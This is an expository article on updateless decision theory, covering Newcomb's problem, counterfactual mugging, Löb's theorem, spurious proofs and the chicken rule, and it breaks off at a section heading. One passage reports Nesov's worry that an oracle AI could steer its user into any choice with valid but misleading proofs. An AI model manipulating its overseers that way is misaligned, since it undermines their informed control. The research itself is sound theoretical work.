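# Open problems in updateless decision theory: spurious proofs, agents that simulate their predictors, and logical uncertainty

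## Background: updateless decision theory and agents that reason by proof

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent follows the policy that was best according to the beliefs it held before observing anything. To find that policy, the agent considers everything that depends on the output of its decision algorithm, which may include a prediction someone else made yesterday about its choice. Wei Dai introduced the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. Contributors to the forum and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then tried to formalize it mathematically.

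The attempt ran into three problems. An agent that acts on formal proofs can correctly prove that the better of two actions has a bad result, and the proof works only because the agent then avoids that action. An agent powerful enough to simulate its own predictor can end up with less money than a weaker agent would. Finally, a fully updateless agent sometimes seems to need to disregard the result of a calculation, and there is no agreed method for doing this, although there is a clear one for disregarding the result of a coin toss.

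### Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a very reliable predictor sets two boxes in front of an agent. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, the predictor puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it expects two-boxing.

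The two main schools of decision theory disagree here. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent considers only what its act causes. The act cannot change what is in the boxes, and both together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque one alone, so the agent takes both. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent treats its act as evidence about what is probably true. Agents who take only the opaque box nearly always find the million, so an EDT agent takes only that box. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, reports that decades of debate have brought no consensus, and complains that authors often declare one theory the winner without defining what it means for a theory to perform well.

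UDT's supporters measure success by how well agents of a given kind do on average. Their opponents can agree that one-boxers do better by this measure and still take both boxes. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a close relative of UDT, considers a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. It maintains that taking both is rational, even though most people who do so leave with $1,000 and almost all who take one leave with $1 million.

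Counterfactual mugging is less intuitive. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict the agent, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega explains all this and asks for the $100. The agent will get nothing back if it pays.

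Before the toss, an agent could have compared two policies:

- pay if asked: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950
- refuse if asked: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

After the toss, the same agent sees only a loss of $100. A UDT agent pays, but CDT and EDT agents refuse. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that CDT and EDT agents would both have seen the value of agreeing if someone had asked them before the toss.

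More exactly, the agent pays if its prior beliefs make paying the better policy. Commenters on Nesov's post invented a second being, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to exactly those agents that would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose that the agent expects to meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. Paying is then worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is better only if *p* is below about one third. An updateless agent still uses this prior probability after it meets Omega, because its policy also determines whether it receives the $10,000 in the cases where it meets No-mega instead.

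### The two ideas in UDT

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, take UDT apart into two ideas, either of which an agent could adopt without the other. The first is to choose policies. A policy is a complete rule that assigns an action to each possible observation, and the agent picks the best such rule by its prior beliefs, then looks up what the rule prescribes for the observation it has in fact made. An early explainer, *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), boils this down to choosing the strategy with the greatest unconditional expected utility. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it as a formula. With the letters changed a little, the value of a policy *f* is

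EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *h*) × V(*h*),

where the sum runs over possible histories *h* of the world, V(*h*) is how good the history is, and M(*f*, *h*) is the probability of *h* on the supposition that the agent's algorithm implements *f*. The agent finds the best policy *f*\* once. When an input X arrives, it returns *f*\*(X).

An updateless agent still uses its observations. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls, which are drawn one at a time. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball is red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The best policy is to state the fraction of red balls among those left, which is also what ordinary Bayesian updating recommends. The two methods differ only when something in the world depends on what the agent would do in a situation other than the one it sees.

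The algorithm in Dai's post of August 2009 took an input and looked for the best output on that input, rather than optimising over whole policies. A commenter under *UDT1.01* notes that the step to policies, which are complete mappings from inputs to outputs, came in a later post, in February 2010. The difference matters when instances with different inputs have to coordinate. Suppose one copy sees the number 1 and another sees 2, each must answer "left" or "right", and they win a prize only if their answers differ. A copy that considers only its own input has no reason to prefer either answer. An agent that optimises over policies can choose one that assigns "left" to 1 and "right" to 2.

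The idea of choosing policies is older than Dai's procedure. Soares and Fallenstein name David Gauthier, who argued for it in 1994; Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who applied it to an infinite decision problem in 2004; and Christopher Meacham, who in 2010 proposed a procedure similar to Dai's.

The second idea is that a UDT agent evaluates its choice as the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm runs. Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player cooperates or defects. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. A CDT agent holds the copy's action constant when it compares its options. If the copy cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating yields 2*p* and defecting yields 2*p* + 1, so the agent defects. The copy does the same, and each gets 1. A UDT agent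 takes into account that the two cannot act differently, because they run the same algorithm. It compares 2 for joint cooperation with 1 for joint defection, and cooperates.

The copy need not be exact. Against an opponent that matches the agent's action 90% of the time, cooperating yields 1.8 on average and defecting yields 1.2. Soares and Fallenstein credit this second idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who reached it independently.

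### Decision problems as programs

Both ideas rest on the phrase "on the supposition that the algorithm returns this", whose meaning Dai left open. He pictured the world as a program that somewhere runs the agent's algorithm as a subroutine. What the subroutine returns affects how the rest of the program runs. The same is true if the program contains, instead of the subroutine, different code that always gives the same output. The agent traces these effects using what Dai called a "mathematical intuition subroutine", a black box that assigns probabilities to the consequences of each output. He identified how it works as an open problem, since it requires a theory of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows.

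A year later, Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, found a way to do without the black box in simple cases. He removed all uncertainty from the problem. The agent is a program A that takes no input and returns an action. The world is a program U that calls A, or depends on it in some other way, and returns a utility. A has access to the source code of both, its own included (a standard programming trick makes this possible). Newcomb's problem then takes a few lines, with 1 for taking the opaque box alone and 2 for taking both:

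```
def U():
    transparent = 1000
    opaque = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0      # the prediction
    if A() == 1:                             # the choice
        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + transparent
```

For the code above, A could replace each call to itself by 1, run the program, do the same with 2, and compare the results. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) explains why this does not work in general. The predictor may be a different program, A2, that always returns what A returns but whose code looks nothing like A's. Substituting only at the visible calls to A would leave A2's prediction unchanged, so A would treat A2 the way CDT treats the copy. A needs a way to discover that its output and A2's always match, however U is written, and it can do this by mathematical proof.

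Slepnev's agent, the generic proof-based agent, works as follows:

1. Search through all proofs up to some fixed length for theorems of the form "if A() = *a*, then U() = *u*".
2. Among the theorems found, pick the one with the highest *u*.
3. Return the corresponding *a*.

In Newcomb's problem, short proofs from the text of U alone show that "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000", so the agent returns 1 and gets the million.

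Soares and Fallenstein give a version without the length limit. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy that provably leads to the outcome being considered. Their example is a blackmailer who has the agent's original source code and can release a computer virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The blackmailer releases the virus only when confident that the agent will pay. The algorithm starts with the best outcome, a loss of zero. There is no proof that paying leads to this outcome, since an agent that pays gets blackmailed, but refusing provably does, since the blackmailer's forecast runs on the same algorithm and so also predicts refusal. The agent therefore refuses, and the blackmailer doesn't release the virus.

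This version needs an oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any proof exists. Its inventors offer it as a definition of the best choice, without claiming that anyone could run it. It also gives no guidance when chance is involved or when no proof of the relevant statement exists.

### Proof, soundness and Löb's theorem

The usual proof system for these agents is Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and induction. Logicians can code programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can also prove statements about what a program returns and about what PA itself proves. A proof system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. For example, if PA is consistent, then adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" gives a system that is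 still consistent but is not sound, because the new axiom is false.

In this setting, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. A system that proves "not P" therefore also proves "if P, then Q" for every Q, which logicians call the principle of explosion. Soares and Fallenstein show how this can cause their algorithm to err. In their example, the options High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the algorithm looks for the best policy available to a program that consists of the single instruction "return Low". PA easily proves that this program does not return Med. It therefore also proves that if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3, so the algorithm may name Med as the best policy.

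The same disaster does not happen when an agent reasons about itself in Newcomb's problem, although one would expect it to, since the agent takes only one of its possible actions. Slepnev calls the reason very weird. Suppose that the agent found a proof of some second value for two-boxing, say "if A() = 2, then U() = 42". Together with the theorem that gives 1,000, this proves that A() is not 2. If the search allows slightly longer proofs, the agent would then also find "if A() = 2, then U() = a trillion", and would therefore return 2. But A is an ordinary program that halts, so PA can prove that A() = 2 by following its run step by step. PA would then be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, the agent finds no such proof, and two-boxing keeps its sensible value of 1,000.

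Some versions of the argument must assume that the proof system is sound, not just consistent. For example, the agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) consults an oracle whose answers PA cannot always derive. If the agent returns an action that PA has proved it will not return, PA has proved something false but may still be consistent.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, limits what a system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. For any sentence S, if PA proves "if PA proves S, then S is true", then PA proves S. PA can therefore prove that a proof of S would be reliable only when it also proves S itself. This is odd, because the reliability of PA's proofs seems like a harmless assumption.

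The reason lies in self-reference. Gödel's methods allow one to build a sentence L that amounts to "if PA proves L, then S". Now suppose that PA proves "if PA proves S, then S", and let PA reason as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves L. Then PA proves "if PA proves L, then S", because that is what L amounts to.
2. PA can check its own proofs, so PA also proves that it proves L. Putting the two together, PA proves S.
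3. By the assumption, S is then true.
4. So if PA proves L, then S. But this is L itself, and PA has just proved it.
5. Since PA has proved L, and can verify that it has, S follows.

When S is "0 = 1", the theorem gives Gödel's result that PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. Slepnev's argument that the agent in Newcomb's problem will one-box assumes that PA is consistent. An onlooker who trusts PA can accept this premise and the conclusion, but the agent cannot use the argument in its own search because PA cannot prove the premise.

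Löb's theorem can help such agents cooperate. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire et al., 2014) studies programs that read each other's source code before they play. Suppose a program cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and it plays against a copy of itself. If each program tried to simulate the other instead, the simulations would never end. Leaving aside limits on proof length, PA can prove that if there is a proof that both cooperate, both will cooperate. By Löb's theorem there is such a proof, so both cooperate. Finding a proof can also make its conclusion true when the outcome is unwelcome. The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent simply chooses between $5 and $10.

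### What would have happened otherwise

It is hard to define what would happen if an agent that is part of its environment did something else. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the problem with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei stands outside his environment and can poke it to see what happens, while Emmy is part of hers, and it is unclear what "choosing" means for her. If Emmy and her world are both deterministic, her source code is compatible with exactly one action, so it is contradictory to suppose that she takes another.

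Each way of evaluating actions runs into this difficulty. An EDT agent with a full description of itself assigns probability zero to every action it will not take, so probabilities conditional on those actions are undefined. Adding a little randomness does not solve the problem. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. Taking that action is then evidence of damage, which makes the action look worse than it is. A CDT agent avoids the contradiction by treating its action as disconnected from whatever produced it, but this holds the behavior of every copy and predictor fixed. Proof search accounts for copies and predictors, but if the agent can prove that it will not take an action, it can derive any consequence from the assumption that it does.

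UDT requires a theory of logical counterfactuals: an account of what would follow if a fixed algorithm returned something other than what it does return. In a companion paper, Soares and Fallenstein call a counterfactual with a logically impossible premise a "counterpossible". They had no satisfactory theory of counterpossibles and were not sure that one exists. They ask which laws of logic a deterministic program would break by returning something else, and what would then happen to all the other programs. They also ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it counts as an agent that could have chosen High.

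An agent can choose badly even if all the conditionals it believes are true, as a reader of Slepnev's post showed with a small example. Suppose U returns 1,000 if A() = 1, and 5 otherwise. Suppose also that the agent is nearly certain that if A() = 1, then U() = 1, and that if A() = 2, then U() = 5. It returns 2 and receives 5, which is 995 less than it would have received by returning 1. The second conditional is true because that is what happened, and the first is true because A() is not 1.

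## Spurious proofs: how a valid proof can lead to the worse action

In the example of the 1,000 and the 5, the agent simply started out with two true beliefs that led it astray. A proof-based agent can get into the same trouble by its own reasoning, even where nothing predicts or copies it. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent takes either $5 or $10, and its utility is the sum it takes. *Embedded Agency* gives a world program and an agent program that looks sensible enough:

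```
def U():
    if A() == 10: return 10
    if A() == 5:  return 5

def A():
    search for proofs, up to some large limit, of sentences of the form
        "if A() = 5, then U() = x, and if A() = 10, then U() = y"
    if a proof with x > y turns up: return 5
    else: return 10
```

Here *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. The agent takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is worth more. Surprisingly, if its proof search is long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

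### The derivation

Let S be the sentence "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0". The first half is harmless. The second half looks false, since U plainly returns 10 when A does. Now reason as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves S, and that the proof is within the agent's search limit.
2. The agent's search then turns up a proof with *x* = 5 and *y* = 0, so A returns 5.
3. U returns whatever A returns, so U() = 5, and the first half of S is true.
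4. "A() = 10" is false, so "if A() = 10, then U() = 0" is true, like every other conditional with that premise.
5. Both halves hold, so S is true.

This argument uses only ordinary logic and the code of two short programs, so PA can carry it out too. PA therefore proves "if PA proves S, then S is true". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves S. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. The proof is valid but spurious, since what it shows about the $10 is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10.

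The derivation assumes that the agent knows its own source code and that of U, which it needs to verify step 2. It also assumes that the proof search is long enough. With a length limit, "PA proves S" has to mean "PA proves S within the limit", so the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. Such a version exists and works for large enough limits.

The most important assumption is about how the agent treats the natural proof, which shows that taking the $5 gives 5 and taking the $10 gives 10. This proof is very short, so the agent above probably finds it early. But the proof doesn't affect the agent's choice, because it has *x* < *y* and the agent acts only on proofs with *x* > *y*. A fairer design would act on the first comparison it proved, whichever action came out ahead. That agent would take the $5 only if it found the proof of S before the natural proof.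 *Embedded Agency* predicts that in a world this simple, it would find the natural proof first and take the $10.

The same trick cannot prove that the agent takes the $10. Eigil Rischel asked why in a comment on *Decision Theory*, the forum version of the material (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), and worked out the answer after another commenter's reply. The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof favouring the $5, and takes the $10 only if it finds no such proof. So even if PA proves "if A() = 10, then U() = 10, and if A() = 5, then U() = 0", it does not follow that the agent takes the $10. An inconsistent PA would also supply a proof favouring the $5, and PA cannot prove that it is consistent, so PA cannot rule out such a proof.

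Abram Demski, one of the post's two authors, adds that the bias could easily be hidden in a theorem prover's search order. That order affects what the agent does, and therefore which sentences about the agent are true, whereas someone who builds a theorem prover usually thinks of the proofs as existing before the search finds them.

### Why nothing false gets proved

PA now proves both S and the natural sentence, which give different values for U() if A() = 10. Together they imply that A() is not 10. That conclusion is true, because the agent takes the $5.

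Given the code of U, S is equivalent to "A() = 5". If S holds, A() cannot be 10, because U() would then have to be both 0 and 10. If A() = 5, both halves of S hold. So the agent takes the $5 because it has proved that it will take the $5. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* illustrates this with a simpler agent, which chooses between coffee, worth 1, and a fatal act, worth −100. The agent performs the fatal act if it can prove that it will, and otherwise drinks coffee. By Löb's theorem it performs the fatal act, and the argument doesn't use the two utilities.

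The five-and-ten argument needs PA to prove "if S is provable, then S" only for the specific sentence S. PA can prove it from the agent's code, which makes S true whenever the agent finds a proof of S. A commenter on *pitfalls with proofs*, a later explainer about a robot that obeys proofs about its own actions, objected that any system able to prove "if P is provable, then P" must be inconsistent. That is right if the system can prove this for every sentence P, because by Löb's theorem it would then prove every P.

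This is consistent with the earlier argument that Slepnev's 2010 agent finds no second value for an action. That agent collects all the theorems it can prove within its limit and acts on the one with the highest utility, so a contradiction about the $10 would make it take the $10. The five-and-ten agent lacks this protection because any proof that ranks the $5 higher settles its choice, whatever else it could prove about the $10.

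### A supplier of valid but misleading proofs

Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs threaten UDT. Nesov and the forum member orthonormal asked for a formal example, and Slepnev (2012) provided one in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. His agent receives a proof P from outside instead of searching for one itself. It checks P and, if P is a valid proof that some action is best, takes that action.

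Slepnev's first attempt failed because P would have to contain statements about A(P), and so about itself in full, and no proof is long enough for that. He therefore introduced a program Q that produces the proof. A proof can refer to "whatever Q returns" without writing it out. The programs are:

```
def U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) == 1 else 10

def A(P):
    check whether P validly proves, for some a and u, the sentence
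        "if A(Q()) = a, then U() = u, and if A(Q()) ≠ a, then U() ≤ u"
    if it does: return a
    otherwise:  decide by some other means
```

Returning 1 is worth 5, and returning anything else is worth 10. A's condition seems exactly right, since it requires a proof that *a* yields *u* and that no other action yields more.

Now let X be the sentence "if A(Q()) = 1, then U() = 5, and if A(Q()) ≠ 1, then U() ≤ 5". Let Q be a program that goes through all possible proofs until it comes to a proof of X, and returns it. X mentions Q and Q mentions X, but the trick that lets a program refer to its own source code takes care of this too. The argument then runs much as before:

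1. Suppose that X is provable. Q eventually reaches a proof of X and returns it.
2. A checks the proof and finds it valid, with *a* = 1 and *u* = 5. It returns 1.
3. U then returns 5, which makes the first half of X true.
4. A(Q()) ≠ 1 is false, so the second half of X is true as well.
5. So if X is provable, X is true. The proof system can verify all this, and by Löb's theorem X is provable.

So Q finds a proof, A accepts it, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10. Checking the proof more carefully would not help A, because the proof has no mistake in it. For any action, not just 1, there is a sentence like X and a supplier like Q that looks for a proof of it, so valid arguments can make this agent do anything.

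In the comments under Slepnev's post, Nesov identified the one difference between Q and an honest proof search. An honest search accepts any proof that settles the question, whereas Q ignores the natural proofs and continues until it finds the one it was written to find. He called this "motivated skepticism". Q's search still ends, because A acts on what Q finds, and this makes the sentence Q is looking for provable. Nesov saw in this a new danger for plans to use a powerful AI only as an oracle that answers questions, since such an oracle could argue its user into anything without stating a falsehood.

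The construction works only if A accepts any valid proof of the right form and Q can predict how A will respond. As written, Q is also too slow to be practical, since it works through all proofs in order, which takes exponential time. Slepnev asked whether a cleverer Q could construct the self-referential proof directly, perhaps by following the steps of Löb's theorem. His own attempt had failed. The commenter gRR sketched a way to assemble such a proof from a few shorter ones, but nobody in the thread checked it.

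### Spurious proofs by accident

Nobody would knowingly give an agent a proof supplier like Q, but Slepnev was more troubled that a badly behaved search might arise by accident. If a long and complicated computation is added to the branch of U that returns 10, the natural proof that this branch returns 10 has to cover the whole computation, so it becomes long. The spurious proof doesn't involve that branch. It needs only the fact that returning 1 yields 5 and the argument that A will return 1, so it stays about as short as before.

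Suppose that the designer, to save time, has the agent look first at the actions likely to have shorter proofs. The agent begins with action 1, and while it is looking only for a proof in favour of that action, it behaves like Q. It may find the spurious proof and stop before considering the better action.

If the long branch returns 0, then returning 1 is best, but the agent may return 1 because of the spurious proof, still without having examined the alternative. A designer who tested the agent only on such cases would not notice the problem.

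It is less certain whether an agent that goes through all proofs in order of length, and acts on the first comparison it finds, can also be misled by a spurious proof. *Embedded Agency* argues informally that it can, because one can replace the universe with another that provably behaves the same but is harder to predict, and the shortest proof will then be a spurious one that skips the hard part of the prediction. Orthonormal had asked in 2012 whether someone could write a universe program U that guarantees this, and Slepnev did not know.

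Commenters then tried to write one. In gRR's first version, U itself searches for a proof that 1 is the best action and, if it finds one, makes 1 the best action. Slepnev objected that the code alone does not establish that a proof of this sentence would make it true, since A might find a different proof earlier and stop there. To rule that out, A's proof system would seem to have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. Another version avoided this by having U look for the desired proof first. But then U finds it whichever agent it faces, so, as gRR recognised, the other action no longer yields 10. The thread ends without an agreed example. Slepnev's construction therefore proves that a selective search can mislead an agent, but the case against a plain search by length is plausible but informal.

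An agent that makes this mistake will not discover it by thinking longer, because it will only find more proofs that it takes the $5. Experience does not help either, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees the result. Demski compares this with a person who knows that she will take the $10 and tries to imagine taking the $5. She may reach an absurd conclusion, such as that she would have to be blind, but it does her no harm because it is about the worse action.

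### Is the search at fault, or the word "if"?

Slepnev concluded that a UDT agent cannot use just any proof searcher, even if all the proofs it returns are valid. On this view, the problem is how the agent searches, not the conditionals it tries to prove, so the designer has to control the search. His 2010 agent supports this view because it uses the same kind of conditionals and avoids the problem by searching more thoroughly. The chicken rule, which makes an agent immediately take any action it proves it will not take, is a similar repair.

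*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein's note from a December 2013 workshop, traces the fault to the comparison between actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had described an agent that takes an action only if it has proved that the action achieves a fixed goal. When the agent takes the action, the premise of the conditional it proved is true, so the goal is achieved if the proof system is sound. The same holds for a satisficer, which accepts any utility above some threshold. A maximizer has to compare its action with others that it will not take, and the conditionals about those other actions have false premises.

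Fallenstein argues that a more modest design has the same fault, which matters because real agents can seldom prove that an action is the best one possible. This design, a "meliorizer", has a fallback action and departs from it only if it can prove that another action yields more. If the fallback is to take the $10 and the alternative is to take the $5, the meliorizer is exactly the agent at the start of this section.

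The rival diagnosis is that the agent uses the wrong kind of conditional. Its conditionals are material implications, which are true whenever the premise is false. Someone who asks what would happen if she took the $10 means something else, because she doesn't think every answer becomes correct once she has decided to take the $5.

A discussion under *What a reduction of “could” could look like* shows how little material implication can do by itself. One commenter wrote Newcomb's problem as a list of axioms, including a rule for maximizing utility. Under this rule, if one action implies a certain utility and a second implies a lower one, the agent does not take the second. Another commenter derived a contradiction. Suppose the agent takes the opaque box alone and gets $1,000,000. Then "the agent takes both boxes" is false, so it implies every statement, including that the utility is 1,000,000,000.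 By the rule, the agent does not take the opaque box alone, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works against any action, so no agent can obey the rule. Proof-based agents avoid this contradiction because they act only on the conditionals they have proved, which are only some of the true ones. But their choices then depend on which conditionals the proof search finds, and hardly at all on the meaning of "if". I think this is the better diagnosis, although it does not provide a fix.

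Some commenters denied that there was a failure to diagnose. An anonymous reader of Slepnev's 2012 post argued that his program A is not a UDT agent. A UDT agent chooses among policies by supposing that it follows each in turn, and without such suppositions any choice is trivially the best, because it is the only one that happens. This is a fair point about the definition, but it leaves open how to write the suppositions down. Ian Televan, in a comment on *Decision Theory*, argued that the five-and-ten program is not defined to maximize anything and returns 5 because it follows its code. Demski replied that the program is still supposed to do well, and that somebody who had not heard of spurious proofs could easily write it. Someone had once seriously proposed something like it.

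Ordinary physical counterfactuals seem an obvious replacement for material implication, but they would make an agent defect against an exact copy of itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma, just as a CDT agent does. The commenter torekp pointed out that such counterfactuals are not mysterious, since we can use the gas laws to work out what the pressure would be if the temperature doubled. Fallenstein, who had once thought that decisions could work this way, explained why the agent would defect. To evaluate an action, one would take the actual state of the world and replace the agent with a version that has decided on that action. Everything else would stay the same, including any exact copy of the agent in the next room. To avoid this, one has to ask what would happen if the agent's program returned something else, which is the question proof search was meant to answer.

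Another suggestion was to keep the agent from reasoning about its own code. In a comment on Slepnev's 2012 post, Dmytry proposed treating the agent's output as an unknown variable. Slepnev answered that the agent must know its own code to recognise itself in the statements it checks. The commenter Gurkenglas wanted every agent to keep an infinitesimal chance of taking each action. Scott Garrabrant, Demski's co-author, replied with an example in which ignoring proofs about oneself is not enough. An agent and its twin run the same code and each face a five-and-ten problem, but both get nothing if they choose differently. The agent disregards any proof about its own action, but if it can prove that its twin takes the $5, then taking the $10 looks worthless. The twin reasons likewise, so the Löbian argument can still work using proofs about the twin. Gurkenglas objected that the twin would also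 have an infinitesimal chance of taking each action, so nobody could prove what it does.

Dmytry also suggested adding a little real randomness to the agent's output so that every action would be possible. Slepnev asked how this would work in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor contains a second instance of the agent. If both instances use the same random source, the problem description already specifies where the agent's copy is. If the sources are independent, the agent can't learn anything about one instance from a chance deviation by the other, and it still has to work out the logical connection between them.

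One might also try to keep material implication and use the length of proofs to tell good conditionals from bad ones. If the shortest proof of a conditional is much shorter than any refutation of its premise, perhaps one can trust it. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that returns 1 if PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10", and otherwise returns 2. Returning 2 is worth 5. Returning 1 is worth 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. Anyone who trusts PA would expect 10 from returning 1, but PA proves that returning 1 gives 0:

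1. Suppose that A() = 1. Then PA proves the conditional that A looks for, and PA can also verify that A returns 1.
2. PA therefore proves that U() = 10, which by the code of U means that PA proves its own consistency.
3. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do this. So PA is inconsistent, and U returns 0.

The agent therefore returns 2 and gets 5. This time PA does not prove the conditional by refuting its premise. If PA could refute "A() = 1", it would prove every conditional with that premise, including the one that A looks for. A would then return 1, and PA would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it has no refutation of the premise of any length, and the conditional passes the test even though it still seems to give the wrong answer.

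*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to rescue the idea by starting from two assumptions, that PA is consistent and that A() = 1. These assumptions contradict each other, so they imply every answer, but some answers have shorter proofs than others. Proving U() = 10 only requires reading the code of U, while proving U() = 0 apparently requires proving Gödel's theorem along the way, which takes much longer. The post therefore proposes a revised conjecture for a restricted class of agents and worlds, but acknowledges that there may be a shorter proof of U() = 0, the wrong answer.

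## Rules that block spurious proofs, and where they fail

The agent in the last section took the $5 because it had proved that it would. In April 2011, Vladimir Nesov found a rule to prevent this. If the agent can prove that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once. This makes the conclusion of any such proof false, so if the agent's proof system is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, it contains no such proof. Forum members call this "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

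### The agent with an oracle

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* builds the rule into an agent. Let S be a formal system such as PA, and let the agent have an oracle that answers whether S proves a given sentence. The agent is then:

```
def A():
    for each action a:
        if S proves "A() ≠ a": return a        # the chicken rule
    for each action a:
        find a u such that S proves "if A() = a, then U() = u"
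        if there is no such u: give up
    return the action with the highest u
```

In Newcomb's problem, where 1 means taking only the opaque box and 2 means taking both boxes, two lemmas show that this agent takes only the opaque box and gets the million.

**Lemma 1.** S proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000". As before, both follow from the code of U alone.

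**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, it proves no other utility for either action. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that S proves some other value, say "if A() = 1, then U() = 42".
2. By Lemma 1, S also proves that the utility would be 1,000,000. U() cannot have both values, so S proves that A() is not 1.
3. The chicken rule then makes A return 1.
4. S has therefore proved something false, and is not sound. The same argument works for action 2.

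If S is sound, the chicken rule never fires, because firing would falsify the statement whose proof triggered it. The agent goes on to the second loop, finds 1,000,000 and 1,000, and returns 1.

Slepnev first wrote that step 4 would make S inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" after a reader corrected him. S can prove a false statement about A and still be consistent. For example, if A checks action 1 before action 2, and S proves "A() ≠ 2" but not "A() ≠ 1", then A returns 2. For S to be inconsistent here, it would also have to prove that A returns 2, which requires proving that "A() ≠ 1" has no proof. Since an inconsistent system proves every sentence, proving that "A() ≠ 1" has no proof would amount to proving that S is consistent, and a consistent S cannot prove its own consistency.

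For the same reason, S cannot prove Lemma 2, which also says that certain sentences have no proof. The agent does well because of a fact about S that the agent cannot prove in S.

Slepnev's 2010 agent needed a limit on the length of proofs, and the decision problem doesn't determine what that limit should be. An agent with an oracle needs no limit. When S proves the utility of every action, the agent's choice is also optimal in a clear sense, since it takes the action with the highest proven utility. If S doesn't prove a utility for some action, the agent gives up. A reader suggested counting such actions as worth 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work, but he was reluctant to call the resulting agent optimal, because unprovable utilities often come up in games between unlike players, for which he had no good solution.

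Nesov at first thought that the rule solved a more general problem, because it forces S to contain a consistent account of what would follow from each action. He then noticed that such accounts are easier to get by replacing A everywhere in the world with an equivalent program that S cannot analyse. But this requires finding every place where A matters, which would already solve the problem that the proofs were meant to solve.

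### Doing without the oracle

The rule also works for an agent that has no oracle and no fixed limit on its search. Slepnev's version, for which he gave Nesov part of the credit, goes as follows:

1. Search for proofs of "if A() = *a*, then U() = *u*" until there is at least one for each action. Let L be the length of the longest proof found.
2. Search all proofs shorter than f(L), where f is a fast-growing function such as 10^L, for a proof that A() ≠ *a* for some action *a*. If one turns up, return that *a*.
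3. Otherwise, return the action with the highest utility found in step 1.

Suppose U returns 5 if A() = 1 and 10 otherwise, and in step 1 the agent finds a spurious proof that returning 2 yields 0. A proof has to state the sentence it proves, so L is probably greater than the length of U's code. U is very simple, so the natural proof that returning 2 yields 10 is much shorter than 10^L. Combining the two proofs gives a proof that A() is not 2, which is still shorter than 10^L. The agent finds this combined proof in step 2 and returns 2. The proof system has then proved something false, so if the system is sound, the agent doesn't find the spurious proof in step 1.

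A reader asked why f must grow so fast, since f(L) = L + 1 would already catch any spurious proof that starts by refuting the action. Slepnev agreed that this should be enough in practice. Nesov answered that an action might have two rival arguments in its favour, one of length L and one of length L + 10, and that so small a difference is no reason to trust the shorter one. A fast-growing f makes the agent test the first argument it finds against all rivals of similar length.

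The guarantee depends on how U is written. If U is replaced by a longer but equivalent program, the proof that the agent chooses well may no longer hold. The agent also fails if a spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the natural one. Slepnev expected that such a case could be constructed, but he had not found one. The trick from the last section, which lengthens only the natural proof by putting a long computation in the better branch, looks like a promising way to construct one.

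### Agents that know their own search order

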